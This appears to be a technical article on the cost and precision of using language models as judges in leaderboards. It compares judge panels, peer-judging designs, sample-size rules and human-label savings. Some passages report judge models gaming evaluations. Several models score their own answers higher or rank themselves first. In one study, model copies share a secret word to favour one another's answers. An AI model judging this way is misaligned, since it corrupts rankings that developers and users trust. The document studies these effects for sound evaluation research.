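The model's average is the mean score the whole panel would give it without random noise. The question effect reflects how hard the question is for the model, and the answer effect reflects how good this answer is compared with others the model might have written. The judge offset is how much more generous or strict a judge is than the panel average, so the judges' offsets add up to zero. The remainder is everything else, including a judge's inconsistency.

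Let Q, A, B and R be the variances of the question effects, answer effects, judge offsets and remainders. If a model writes m answers to each of k questions, and J judges drawn at random from a panel of P grade all of them, its average score has a variance of

Q/k + A/(k × m) + R/(k × m × J) + (B/J) × (P − J)/(P − 1)

Adding questions reduces the first three terms but not the last, because the number of questions, k, does not appear in it. A strict judge is just as strict on the thousandth question as on the first. The last term reaches zero only when J equals P, that is, when the whole panel takes part.

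The next table shows the size of each term for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, where judges score answers from 1 to 10. It assumes one answer per question and one judge chosen at random from five.

| Source | Variance of one score | Contribution with 80 questions | Contribution with 800 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.634 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Answer | 0.076 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Judge | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
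| Remainder | 0.564 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Total | | 0.355 | 0.341 |

Using ten times as many questions would multiply the cost of generation and judging by ten but reduce the variance by only 4%. The choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance for all five models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

The risk to a ranking is smaller than that percentage suggests, because a ranking changes only when a judge favors some models over others. For example, GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.47 points above Gemini 3 Flash's, while the other four judges scored Gemini's answers 0.11 to 0.19 points higher than GPT-5.2's.

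### Rotating judges over the questions

To rotate a panel of five, the evaluator shuffles the questions. The first judge then grades the answer to question 1, the second grades question 2, and so on through the fifth, after which the first judge grades question 6. Each judge contributes the same number of scores to the average, so the offsets cancel.

In the running example, each of the five judges would grade 20 of the 65th model's 100 answers. At gpt-6-astra's prices, the judging would cost $2.40, the same as with one judge. If all five judges graded every answer, it would cost $12.00. For the first 64 models, it would cost $153.60 instead of $768.

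Zhu and colleagues compared rotation with two alternatives that use the same number of judge calls. With t calls per question, the variance that remains, apart from the question effects, is:

| Method | Answers per question | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| All P judges grade each answer | t/P | (P × A + R) / (k × t) |
| A random judge grades each answer | t | (A + B + R) / (k × t) |
| Judges rotate | t | (A + R) / (k × t) |

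Rotation always has the lowest variance, or ties for it. Random assignment leaves some judge bias because one judge may by chance grade more answers than another. Having all the judges grade every answer removes that bias but covers fewer answers with the same number of calls.

To test this, Zhu and colleagues had five models answer MT-Bench's 80 questions ten times each and had the same five models judge every answer, producing 4,000 scores per model. They then drew 5,000 smaller samples for each method and checked how often a sample's ranking differed from the whole panel's ranking on all the data.

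| Method | Different model in first place, 5 calls per question | Different model in first place, 50 calls | Kendall's tau, 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | 51.3% | 49–51% | 0.661 |
| Random judge | 32.8% | 6.7% | 0.916 |
| All five judges | 27.2% | 2.5% | 0.938 |
| Rotation | 20.0% | 0.2% | 0.960 |

A single judge did no better with ten times as many calls, as the formula predicts. The top two models were hard to tell apart, with averages of 8.75 and 8.72. The models were easier to tell apart on MindEval, which scores simulated mental-health support sessions. There, a single judge disagreed with the panel's first choice in 20% of samples, while all three methods that used several judges always matched it.

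The comparison counts only judge calls. Leaving out the cost of generating answers favors rotation, because with five calls per question, rotation needs five answers to each question and a full panel needs one. With generation included, evaluating the 65th model would cost $25.00 with rotation and $14.60 with the full panel. Given GPT-5.2's variances, the full panel would leave about 14% less variance for the same money. Rotation would leave less only if an answer cost less than about two-thirds of a judge call.

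The cheapest form of rotation, with one answer and one call per question, costs $5.00 for the 65th model. The ranking tests used at least five calls per question, so only the formula supports this version. With 80 questions and GPT-5.2's variances, the remaining noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 points, too much to separate two models that are 0.03 apart. For more precision, it is better to add new questions than to ask for second answers to old ones, because new questions also reduce the question variance.

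### When rotation fails

Rotating through several judges costs about as much as using one only if their prices are similar. If one of five judges is priced like gpt-6-astra and the other four like gpt-6-luna, 100 rotated calls cost about 50 cents. The expensive judge accounts for 96% of that cost but gives only a fifth of the verdicts. Zhu and colleagues note that giving each judge an equal number of turns is then no longer the best way to spend the money, and they leave finding a better split to future work.

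Rotation also can't remove a bias that all the judges share. If every member prefers answers with headings and bullet points, the panel's average contains the same preference. Rotation keeps a weak judge's errors too, because it reproduces the panel's average, which includes them. In the MT-Bench test, Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself in a tie for first place, though the panel as a whole ranked it last.

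A judge may be strict about mathematics and lenient about essays. Rotation cancels only its average strictness. The shuffle is essential because it turns the rest into noise, which shrinks as the evaluator adds questions. If every fifth question on an unshuffled list were about mathematics, one judge in a panel of five would grade all of the mathematics, and a model strong in that subject would gain or lose according to that judge's standards. It matters much less if the questions don't divide evenly among the judges, since a panel of five leaves at most four calls over.

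Both benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues used score one answer at a time. When judges compare answers with a baseline, as in the running example, a lenient judge can't simply add half a point to every result, so the offsets may not cancel as neatly. Rotation is also a poor choice when individual verdicts matter, because it makes only one call per question. A developer who asks why her model failed question 37 gets one judge's opinion rather than a majority verdict.

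## Counting the cost when every model judges every other

With peer judging, each new model is both another competitor and another judge. The number of judge calls therefore grows much faster than it would with a fixed panel, which stays the same size as models are added.

### Why the calls grow with the cube of the number of models

Suppose every model judges every pair of other models on every question. There are n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs. The two models in a pair don't judge their own answers, which leaves n − 2 judges. With k questions,

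calls = k × n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) / 2

With many models, the number of calls is close to kn³/2, so doubling the number of models multiplies the calls by about eight. The running example has 2,016 pairs, 62 judges for each pair and 100 questions, or 12,499,200 calls. At gpt-6-astra's prices, these would cost about $300,000, compared with $4,838 for a single judge comparing every pair. Judging each pair in both orders would double the peer-judging total to about 25 million calls, while generating the answers would still cost $166.40.

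Adding the 65th model takes 604,800 calls. The new model forms 64 pairs with the existing models, and 63 judges compare each pair on 100 questions, which takes 403,200 calls. The new model also has to judge the 2,016 older pairs, which adds 201,600. All the calls cost $14,515 at gpt-6-astra's prices, and letting the new model compete but not judge saves a third of that.

A single-judge benchmark can use a cheap judge, but peer judging means paying for every model on the leaderboard. Each of the 64 models makes 195,300 calls. If half of them cost as much as gpt-6-astra and half as much as gpt-6-luna, the total is about $151,500, and the expensive half accounts for 99% of it.

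### How Decentralized Arena skips most comparisons

*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ranked 66 models using a form of peer judging that avoids comparisons with easily predicted results. The method starts with six seed models, each of which judges every pair that does not include it. With 100 questions, this takes 15 pairs × 4 judges × 100 questions, or 6,000 calls.

The remaining models join the ranking one at a time by binary search. All the other ranked models first judge the new model's answers against those of the model in the middle of the current ranking. If the new model wins most of the verdicts, the search continues in the upper half of the ranking, and otherwise in the lower half. Each comparison halves the number of possible places, so finding a place among 64 models takes about six comparisons.

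Models ranked next to each other are the hardest to tell apart, so the software compares the new model again with those just above and below it, using the remaining models as judges. If the new model's rank changes, the software repeats the check around its new position until the order stops changing.

A version of the Bradley-Terry model then turns the verdicts into ratings, giving more weight to highly rated judges. The weighting needs no extra calls. On MT-Bench questions, it raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.949 to 0.957.

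Yin and colleagues also reduced the number of questions. They had a small group of models produce a separate ranking for each candidate question, averaged these rankings, and kept the questions whose rankings agreed best with the average. When they chose 32 of MT-Bench's 80 questions this way, the result matched Chatbot Arena better than a random choice did, although the random choice also did well. However, the method discards questions that rank models in an unusual order, and some of those may test a skill that the others miss.

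Choosing questions also has a one-off cost. Yin and colleagues used 15 models for this step. If those models go through the same binary search, each candidate question takes about 330 judge calls, so choosing 100 questions from 1,000 would take about 330,000 calls, or $80 at gpt-6-luna's prices.

### Testing the stated growth

Yin and colleagues state that full peer judging grows as kn³ and binary search as kn log n, but the first formula is for building the whole leaderboard and the second is for adding one model.

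Evaluating the 65th model takes 37,800 calls before any re-ranking, with 63 judges each making six comparisons on each of 100 questions. That is a sixteenth of the 604,800 calls in full peer judging, and it costs $907 at gpt-6-astra's prices.

Building the list means repeating the search for almost every model, with more judges each time, so the total number of calls grows as kn² log n. For 64 models, the searches and the seed round take about 1.04 million calls and cost roughly $25,000, a twelfth of the cost of full peer judging. That saving is far smaller than the 683-fold reduction implied by the two stated formulas, n³ and n log n, for the same number of models.

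### What binary search saved in practice

Yin and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the number of judgments and the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena. The last row comes from a separate test of single judges, in which the full method scored 0.956 on MT-Bench and 0.952 on mathematics.

| Method | MT-Bench judgments | Correlation | Mathematics judgments | Correlation |
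|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search and re-ranking | 521,495 | 0.957 | 808,074 | 0.962 |
| Binary search only | 320,715 | 0.952 | 489,741 | 0.961 |
| Re-ranking only | 352,245 | 0.954 | 520,580 | 0.959 |
| All pairs | 2,245,874 | 0.956 | 3,660,355 | 0.962 |
| Best single judge, Qwen2 | – | 0.938 | – | 0.942 |

Comparing all pairs took more than four times as many judgments as the full method and didn't match Chatbot Arena any better. Binary search alone took about a seventh as many judgments as comparing all pairs.

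Re-ranking is harder to justify, because on MT-Bench it added 63% to the number of judgments and 0.005 to the correlation. The order in which models join also affects the result, so Yin and colleagues repeated the test with five random orders. The correlation averaged 0.957 (standard deviation 0.002) with re-ranking and 0.953 (0.003) without it. Re-ranking probably helps a little, but an evaluator on a tight budget could skip it. Widening the window from one neighbor on each side to three added another 71% to the judgments and lowered the correlation to 0.955.

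The gain over a single judge is also modest, at 0.018 on MT-Bench and 0.010 on mathematics. One judge running the same binary search would need 600 calls to place the 65th model, which would cost $14.40 instead of $907. Peer judging does protect against picking a bad judge. Llama-3-70B's ranking had a correlation of only 0.815 on MT-Bench, and in one list of 15 models it ranked itself first, while its peers ranked it ninth. Yin and colleagues name GPT-4o as another single judge but give no result for it, so the comparison may be missing the strongest single judge.

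### How many models judged in the test

The reported judgment counts are lower than the described method implies. If all 66 models judged one another on 100 questions, comparing all pairs would take about 13.7 million calls, six times the number in the MT-Bench test and about 12 times as many as binary search would take. The reported ratio between the two methods is 7. Yin and colleagues don't state how many models, judges and questions the test used.

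Two explanations fit both the total and the ratio. About 31 models may have judged one another on 80 questions, with each pair of answers presented in both orders, or a fixed group of about 26 judges may have ranked all 66 models on about 40 questions. The second explanation is plausible because Yin and colleagues considered 26 open-source models suitable and, in another test, varied the number of judges from 8 to 26.

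With a fixed group of judges, the cost of building the whole leaderboard does grow as kn log n, as stated. But the design is then a large panel that newly added models do not join.

### Comparisons are not dollars

Yin and colleagues say their method costs only slightly more than single-judge benchmarks. They found dollar costs hard to calculate, so they counted comparisons per model instead.

The gap still looks large when judgments are counted per model. The 521,495 judgments on MT-Bench average about 7,900 for each of the 66 models, and MT-Bench is only one of nine question sets behind the overall ranking. AlpacaEval uses 805 judgments per model, and WildBench uses 3,072 because it compares each model with three baselines on 1,024 tasks.

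Counting comparisons also gives a call to a 2-billion-parameter model the same weight as a call to a frontier model. The 37,800 calls for the 65th model would cost $907 if every judge were priced like gpt-6-astra and $9.07 if they were all priced like gpt-6-luna.

Comparison counts alone can make peer judging look too expensive or too cheap. Salinas and colleagues' best large open-weight judge cost 48 cents per 1,000 judgments. At that price, 7,900 judgments cost $3.79, less than the $10 that LMSYS gave for judging one model on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo. The claim of a similar cost may therefore hold in dollars for a leaderboard of small models, even though the comparison counts don't support it. It would not hold if many of the judges were priced like gpt-6-astra.

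Yin and colleagues' own results include a much cheaper alternative, MixEval, which needs no comparisons. In the test with 66 models, MixEval had a correlation of 0.965 with Chatbot Arena, while Decentralized Arena had 0.974.

### Comparing every model with one baseline

The number of judgments grows with n³ because the number of pairs grows with n² and the number of judges grows with n. An evaluator can limit either the pairs or the judges.

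Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, kept all the judges but compared fewer pairs. They had 20 models give advice on 100 personal dilemmas. Every model then compared each model's answers, including its own, with those of a baseline, Qwen-1.5-32B. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, so it gave 200 verdicts on each of the 19 models other than the baseline. That made 76,000 verdicts in all. Judging every pair of models in both orders would have taken 684,000.

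The number of calls in this design grows as kn². Without an order swap or self-judging, the running example takes 403,200 calls, well below the 1.04 million for binary search. Adding a 65th model takes another 12,800 calls, half for the other models to judge it and half for it to judge them.

Relying on one baseline loses some precision and may favor models from the baseline's family. Qwen-1.5-110B ranked first with the council, ahead of GPT-4o, but 20th on Chatbot Arena. Zhao and colleagues suspect it benefited from being compared only with a smaller model from its own family.

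### Keeping the number of judges fixed

In *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023), the number of calls grows with the cube of the number of models, as in full peer judging. Five models judged their own and one another's answers to 80 questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, which takes 8,000 calls. Li, Patel and Du acknowledge this growth and suggest using only a few random or top-ranked models as judges. With five judges for every pair, the running example would need about 1 million calls, and the total would grow as kn² for k judges and n models.

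*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) limits both the number of judges and the number of pairs. Five top-ranked models judge each match, excluding the two contestants and models from the same families. As in a Swiss-system chess tournament, each model faces only about log₂ n opponents of similar rank, so the number of judgments for the whole leaderboard grows as kn log n.

The appendix on costs makes the opposite mistake to Decentralized Arena's. It gives n log n as the number of pairings needed to add one model, but that is the number for the whole tournament. Adding a 65th model takes seven pairings.

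Auto-Arena's debates offset some of the saving. In each match, two models answer a question, criticize each other and ask follow-up questions over eight turns. Because each debate depends on the opponent, the evaluator can't reuse stored answers. With 40 debates per pairing, the 65th model would take part in 280 debates containing 2,240 turns, whereas a benchmark with stored answers needs only 100 new answers.

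Zhao, Zhang and colleagues estimate that their first tournament, with nine models, cost about $45, or $5 per model. Each model faced four opponents, making 18 pairings and 720 debates, which works out to about 6 cents per debate. That has to cover eight turns and ten judge calls, because the judges vote, read one another's verdicts and vote again. Turns could run to at least 300 words, so a full debate could reach 3,200 tokens. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, just having one judge read it twice would cost 6.4 cents. The $45 estimate therefore looks low unless most debates were much shorter.

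Letting judges discuss their verdicts doubles the number of judge calls. In the nine-model tournament, discussion raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.883 to 0.917, an increase that could come from a few models changing places in the ranking. The probability of two judges agreeing rose from 53% to 64%, but judges who have read one another's verdicts are no longer independent. Li and colleagues also tested discussion on 140 questions. GPT-4's initial verdicts cost about $20, and discussing them with Claude cost another $24 in OpenAI charges. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to at most 75.0%.

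### Judging a sample

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) used peer judging to measure values such as kindness. It collected verdicts for only a sample of the combinations of judge, pair and question, and used a statistical model to fill in the rest.

Ranking eight models took about 30,000 comparisons, and ranking 37 took 140,000. Both come to roughly 3,800 comparisons per model, so the number of comparisons grew in proportion to the number of models. Covering every combination of model pair, outside judge and scenario for the larger group would have taken 46.6 million comparisons, and the sample was 0.3% of that.

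Sampling makes the scores noisier. When Chang and colleagues split their data into separate samples, the difference between the resulting scores was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving the noise takes about four times as many comparisons.

Each comparison can also take five calls: two for the models' answers, two for the judge's notes on those answers, and one for the judge to choose between them. At that rate, 140,000 comparisons would need 700,000 calls. The actual number should be lower, because EigenBench reuses some answers and can collect verdicts on several criteria in one call.

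The next table shows what the other designs would cost in the running example. The figures are based on 100 questions per comparison, one verdict per judge, no order swap and gpt-6-astra's prices. They exclude the cost of generation, re-ranking and discussion.

| Design | Growth of the whole leaderboard | Calls for 64 models | Calls for the 65th | Judging cost for the 65th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
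| Every model judges every pair | kn³ | 12,499,200 | 604,800 | $14,515 |
| Binary search, as in Decentralized Arena | kn² log n | 1.04 million | 37,800 | $907 |
| Five judges compare all pairs | kn² | 1,008,000 | 32,000 | $768 |
| All models judge against a baseline, as in Language Model Council | kn² | 403,200 | 12,800 | $307 |
| Five judges, Swiss pairing, as in Auto-Arena | kn log n | 96,000 | 3,500 | $84 |
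| One judge, one baseline | kn | 6,400 | 100 | $2.40 |

The call counts do not measure precision, where binary search and Swiss pairing have an advantage because they mostly compare models of similar strength.

### Paying for weak judges

In peer judging, the evaluator pays for verdicts from every model, including those at the bottom of the ranking. Several peer-judging methods reduce the weak models' influence after the evaluator has paid for their verdicts.

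In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4 got 48.8% of the weight and Claude got 37.7%. The other three judges made 60% of the calls but had only 13.5% of the weight. The formula always gives the lowest-ranked model a weight of zero, so a fifth of the calls had no effect on the final scores. The weighted verdicts matched human preferences 67.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. A group of three judges, GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5, reached 66.6%.

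Giving more weight to higher-ranked models assumes that they are also better judges. The improvement from weighting in Decentralized Arena supports this, but in the Language Model Council, a model's success at giving advice correlated only weakly with its qualities as a judge. Mistral Large came 15th out of 20 as a contestant but separated 73.7% of model pairs as a judge, more than any other member. The whole council also separated 73.7% when it decided by majority vote, and 90.5% when every verdict counted separately. Whether the assumption holds may depend on the task. Chang and colleagues expect kind models to be good judges of kindness, but doubt that plainspoken models are better at judging plainspokenness.

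Peer judging also gives several votes to a company with several models on the leaderboard. Chang and colleagues tested this by telling copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to include a secret word in their answers and to prefer answers that contained it. Their scores rose rapidly as the number of copies increased from one to five. The three other versions of the model in the test kept roughly the same scores relative to one another, partly because the copies did not always follow the instruction.

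A large group reduces the effect of any one bad judge. In simulations, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues added judges that voted at random, and larger councils were less affected by them. But adding more judges or questions helped much less beyond about nine judges and 50 questions. A council of that size needs less than a quarter of the calls the full council made.

A council of seven small models produced a ranking of nine contestants that had a correlation of 0.88 with people's ranking, compared with 0.92 for all 20 judges. In the running example, nine judges comparing each model with a baseline on 50 questions would need 28,800 calls, which would cost $691 at gpt-6-astra's prices. Using all 64 models as judges on all 100 questions would cost $9,677.

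## Bringing the designs to the same precision

Adding the 65th model costs $5.00 on the 100-question benchmark and $416 in the arena, not counting the voters' time, but the arena's result is far more precise. If the model meets opponents of about its own strength, its rating has a margin of error of about ±68 points after 100 judgments and about ±8 after 8,000 votes. The benchmark would need 8,000 questions to reach ±8, and answering and judging them would cost $400, almost the same as the arena costs the evaluator in cash.

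That comparison treats a judge call as equal to a person's vote. It also leaves out the cost of the questions, which arena visitors supply for free. Writing them would cost $80,000 at the $10 each assumed earlier. Still, the eightyfold difference in price came almost entirely from the number of judgments, so an evaluator should decide how small a difference between models she wants to detect before comparing prices.

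### How many judgments separate two models

The preference margin, δ, is the distance between one half and the share of judgments that one model wins. A model that wins 56% of the time has a margin of 0.06.

Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator collects n judgments. By chance alone, the share that one model wins will vary around one half with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. To keep false alarms to 5%, she should declare a winner only if the share is at least 1.960 standard deviations from one half. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference (a power of 90%), the true margin has to exceed that threshold by another 1.282 standard deviations. So

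δ = (1.960 + 1.282) × 0.5/√n, which gives n ≈ 2.63/δ²

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends this rule for planning human evaluations, and the same arithmetic applies to judge calls. The last column below shows the cost of comparing the 65th model with one rival whose answers are already stored, at 5 cents per question for the new answer and the judgment.

| True win rate | Margin | Gap in rating points | Judgments needed | Benchmark cost |
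|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.162 | 117 | 100 | $5.00 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 70 | 263 | $13.15 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 42 | 731 | $36.55 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 14 | 6,575 | $328.75 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many judgments. With 100 questions, an evaluator can reliably tell two models apart only if one beats the other by about 66% to 34%. If the true split is 56% to 44%, she has roughly a one in five chance of detecting it, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

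Some designs need more judgments than the table shows. The rule counts only decisive judgments, so if 30% of an arena's votes are ties or "both are bad", getting 731 decisive votes takes about 1,044 votes in total. An evaluator who compares each model with a baseline instead of with each other needs about twice as many questions, because chance affects both results. With 100 questions, she can separate two models only at about 72% to 28%, though she may do somewhat better if the two models tend to win on the same questions.

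### How close real models are

Most pairs of models in older data are easy to separate. Lee examined 34 pairs with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena, and the median margin was 0.321, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But six pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, with a median of 0.072, which takes about 500 votes. A margin of exactly 0.10 takes only 263, although Lee's introduction gives 500 as the minimum for any margin up to 0.10.

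In the MT-Bench data, three of the 15 model pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and the median margin among those three was 0.037. Detecting a margin that small takes about 1,900 votes, but the study collected only about 200 per pair. Close pairs were even more common in a coding arena, where they made up 41% of comparisons.

In Lee's own figures, MT-Bench's median margin was 0.285, smaller than Arena's, and its closest pairs were closer. These figures don't support Lee's argument that a curated set of questions like MT-Bench produces larger margins than an arena's open-ended prompts and so needs fewer judgments. Lee also reports that, for the same pairs of models, results varied 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. But Arena prompts almost never repeat, so nearly every prompt has a single vote, and the calculation counts differences between voters as differences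 between prompts. Adding both kinds of variation together reduces the ratio to about 1.3.

### Why choosing the prompts cleverly seldom helps

Lee proved that collecting more judgments on the prompts where the models differ most can't reduce the total needed by much when the difference is spread evenly over many types of prompt. Each judgment's information is roughly proportional to the square of the margin on that prompt, so if all types have similar margins, a judgment on one type is about as informative as a judgment on any other. An evaluator who neglects some types will miss the difference between the models if it is mainly on those types. The safest plan is to sample each type in proportion to how common it is.

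The exception is when two models differ mainly on a few types of prompt. Suppose they are equal on nine out of ten equally common types, and one wins 70% of the time on the tenth. Its overall margin is 0.02, which takes 6,575 judgments to detect, but 66 judgments on the tenth type alone would be enough. The evaluator would first have to find that type with a small trial on all ten. Lee found that differences were rarely this concentrated in either dataset.

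Concentrating the judgments on one type of prompt also narrows the result to how the models differ on that type. The evaluator still has to weight that result by how common the type is before ranking the models overall.

### Extra judges on the same questions

A panel of five judges gives 500 verdicts on 100 questions, but these provide far less information than verdicts on 500 different questions would. If every judge overlooks the same error in an answer, all five verdicts on that question will be wrong.

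The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges who would average out their errors equally well. For J judges,

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always make the same mistakes. Five judges with r = 0.4 have an effective number of 5/2.6, or 1.9. Adding more such judges can never raise it above 1/r, which is 2.5. The formula comes from survey research, where it corrects for respondents who resemble one another.

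Three studies in 2026 measured these shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli, tested the nine-model panel described earlier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, compared small open-weight judges with leading commercial models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. *SynthAVE* used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops.

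| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges*, sentence inference | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Nine Judges*, RewardBench | The same 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

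In Kohli's test, five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones, and adding four more raised that number only to 2.18. Asking all nine to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same kind of task.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Kohli found a much smaller gap, and the three most similar pairs of judges came from different companies. Even a different kind of model can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when Jev, the decision model that writes no text, made mistakes on a set of medical answers, three ordinary language models repeated them 55.8% of the time. The rate would be 27.5% if the errors were independent.

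A high effective number doesn't make a panel accurate. On the 400 comparisons that every judge in Hossain and colleagues' study completed, the ten small judges had an effective number of 3.75, but their majority verdict was right only 60% of the time. The three commercial models had an effective number of 1.41 and were right 93% of the time. The effective number is useful for deciding whether another judge of similar quality is worth paying for.

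In the extreme case, the extra judge is a copy. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) added four exact copies of one judge to a panel of seven. The number of calls rose from seven to 11, and a method that weighted judges by their estimated reliability became less accurate because it counted the copied judge's opinion five times.

### When to buy questions and when to buy judges

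For a leaderboard, extra judges add even less information than their error correlation suggests, because judges also agree when they are right. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Any two of them will give the same verdict on 81% of questions. If the two models being compared win about equally often, the verdicts have a correlation of 0.62. Putting 0.62 in the formula makes 500 verdicts on 100 questions worth about 144 independent judgments. Even with more such judges, the total for 100 questions could not exceed 162, far below the 731 judgments that a 56% win rate requires.

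Up to that limit, the panel's value depends on the price of a judge. At gpt-6-astra's price, five verdicts on each of the 65th model's 100 answers cost $14.60 including generation, while a longer benchmark of 144 questions with one judge costs $7.20. At gpt-6-luna's price, the panel costs $2.72 and the longer benchmark $3.78. A panel of cheap judges can therefore save money, but only for small improvements in precision.

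Evaluators who treat every verdict as independent will overstate their confidence. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of samples of 100 comparisons and tested each sample for a significant difference in two ways. They found one in 79% of samples when they counted every judge's vote separately, and in 52% when they counted each comparison once. On mathematics questions, the two methods almost always agreed. The safe procedure is to combine the panel's verdicts on each question first, then calculate the uncertainty from the number of questions.

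### Errors that a larger budget can't fix

An evaluator can make up for a judge's random errors by using more questions, but this makes the evaluation more expensive. Suppose people prefer model A 56% of the time, and a judge matches their preference on 80% of comparisons, whichever model they prefer. The judge will choose A only 53.6% of the time. A's margin over 50% shrinks from 0.06 to 0.036, so the evaluator needs about 2,030 judgments instead of 731.

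If a judge is biased toward one model, adding questions only makes the wrong result look more certain. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge likes one model's formatting and gives it 53% of the wins. After about 2,920 judgments, the evaluator has a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference that people wouldn't recognize. Adding or rotating judges doesn't help if they share the preference.

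A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can reverse their order. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved this for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the judge knows the right answer to 80 of 100 questions. Both models also get those 80 right, and of the other 20, model A gets five right and model B gets 15. Whenever a model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the answer wrong. When both are wrong, they must have given the same answer, so the judge marks it correct. Model A, which answered 85 correctly, therefore scores 95, and model B, which answered 95 correctly, scores 85.

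Real models don't fit this pattern so neatly, but Dorner and colleagues found that using Llama-3-70B's answers as the key for MMLU badly distorted the ranking of the ten best models. Llama-3-70B had answered 79% of the questions correctly.

A high agreement rate doesn't rule out such errors. If a judge agrees with the truth 85% of the time, its verdicts could in the worst case raise one model's score by 15 points and lower another's by 15. Without further information, the evaluator can be sure of the order only if the scores differ by more than 30 points. Most judges are much less biased than that, but she needs human verdicts on the models she is ranking to know whether hers is.

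### How many human labels a judge can save

An evaluator can correct for an AI judge's bias by having people label a sample of the answers the judge has graded. She subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its score on a much larger set. If the judge gives a model 70% overall but scored it four points too high on the labeled sample, the corrected score is 66%. The correction removes the bias on average, but its uncertainty depends on the number of human labels.

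Dorner and colleagues worked out how much human labeling this approach can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, the best possible method makes each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, no matter how many judge calls the evaluator buys. They then proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. In that case, a judge can at most halve the number of human labels.

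The proof assumes that each verdict is either right or wrong (or either a win or a loss), that the evaluator samples questions at random, and that the method corrects the bias without modeling how it varies from question to question. "No better" means the judge's agreement rate with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score.

This last condition usually fails when two models are close, because the model's score is its win rate, around 50%, and a useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The general formula still applies. If both models win about half the time and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one.

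| Judge's agreement with people | ρ² | Most that one human label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.33 labels |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1.56 labels |
| 85% | 0.49 | 1.96 labels |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.78 labels |

A judge would therefore have to agree with people more than 85% of the time on close pairs to save more than a factor of two, and agreement tends to be lowest on those pairs. When Dorner and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two for all six models. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's stated probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the possible saving somewhat, bringing it slightly above a factor of two for one more model.

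Adding a judge can reduce the total bill by a smaller percentage than it reduces human labeling. Suppose careful voters cost $2 per comparison and an evaluator wants the precision of 731 human judgments. Using human votes alone, she would spend about $1,500, including the cost of generating the answers at gpt-6-astra's prices. With ρ² at one half and ten extra judge-only comparisons for every human one, she needs only 399 human judgments, but she also has to generate and judge answers for another 3,990 comparisons. The total is then about $1,130, so her human labeling falls by 45% and her bill by 25%. If the models and the judge were priced like gpt-6-luna, the bill would also fall by nearly 45%.

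The limit is less restrictive when judging is much easier than answering. Checking a proposed solution may take less skill than finding one, and a judge trained for a narrow task may be better at it than any general model. An evaluator comparing small, inexpensive models can also use a much stronger judge.

### What rank correlation hides

Developers of automatic benchmarks usually support them by reporting a high rank correlation with Chatbot Arena. This correlation can stay high even when many neighboring models are in the wrong order. In a ranking of 64 models, swapping first place with second, third with fourth, and so on puts every model in the wrong place, but the Spearman correlation with the original ranking is still 0.999. Reversing only the top five models also gives 0.999. Small differences, such as Decentralized Arena's 0.957 against 0.938 for one judge, are therefore weak evidence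 about which method better orders the leading models.

Gao and colleagues measured the problem by calculating the correlation only for pairs of models with similar Arena ratings, excluding pairs that Arena's votes couldn't separate. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's questions, Kendall's tau fell by about 0.25 when they kept only pairs whose ratings were within about 40 points. A 40-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 56% for the higher-rated model.

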